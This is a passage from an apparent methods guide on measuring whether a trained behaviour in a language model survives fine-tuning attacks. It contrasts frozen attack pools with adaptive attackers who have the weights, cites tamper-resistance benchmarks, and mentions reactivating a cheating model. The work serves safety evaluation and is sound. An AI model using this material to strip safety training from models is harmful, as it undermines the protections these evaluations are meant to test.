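An attacker who has a model's weights can study the model before choosing how to attack it. A researcher who freezes the attack pool before training rules this out. Her result is easier to trust as a comparison between models, but it may be weak evidence of how a model would hold up against an attacker who looks for a weakness and keeps trying. Defences that held up against a fixed attack have failed against attackers who adapted, even if only by training for longer, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Few Steps Further*.

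He and colleagues made one such change, repeating the reactivation with learning rates from a quarter of the original to five times the original. The ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same, but at the highest rate every method lost much of its effect on the cheating model after 2,000 examples. A frozen attack may therefore rank methods correctly and still make all of them look safer than they are.

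The researcher can get both kinds of evidence by splitting the experiment into two arms. In the frozen arm, she fixes the attack prompts, responses, learning rate and number of steps before training, and gives every model the same attack. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) is a good example to follow for this arm. It ran the same attacks on eleven models for 500 steps and scored the models every 100 steps on 100 fixed questions per benchmark. Some models recovered temporarily during the attack, so a single score at the end would have depended on when the attack stopped.

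Dahlgren and Muhamed also multiply each model's safety score by its score for general ability, which prevents a broken model from ranking first. One defended version of Llama 3 averaged 0.917 for safety over the attack but only 0.144 for ability, and ranked last. A persistence experiment should also report the two scores separately, since readers can't tell from the product which one fell.

In the adaptive arm, the researcher gives the trained model to people who try to remove the behaviour by any method they like, within a fixed budget of, say, 20 training runs and 1,000 prompts. They may study the model's responses and test their attacks on the development set, but they don't see the evaluation questions or any scores based on them. Because they need the trained model to write their attacks, the researcher can't freeze the attack pool before training. She can still freeze the budget, the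 attackers' access and the rule for choosing the final attack, then record that attack before looking at the evaluation results.

The final attack needs a fresh score because its development score overstates its success. If all 20 attacks were equally strong and their scores had independent standard errors of 5 percentage points, the one that appeared most successful would understate persistence by about 9 points. The researcher should also run the final attack on the untrained model and check the attacked model's general ability, as she would in the frozen arm.

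If persistence is 50% in the frozen arm and 20% in the adaptive arm, the behaviour partly survives ordinary counter-training, but an attacker who has studied the model can mostly remove it. The 20% is only the lowest figure these attackers reached with this budget, and better attackers might reach zero. A comparison of two training methods needs an adaptive arm for each, with the same budget.

Deliberate reuse also fits naturally in the adaptive arm. The researcher can give two teams of attackers the same resources, except that only the first team gets the training pool. If the first team reduces persistence to 20% and the second only to 45%, having the data may have helped, and keeping it private could offer some protection. But the first team may have been more skilled, so the researcher should repeat the test on a second model with the teams' access swapped.
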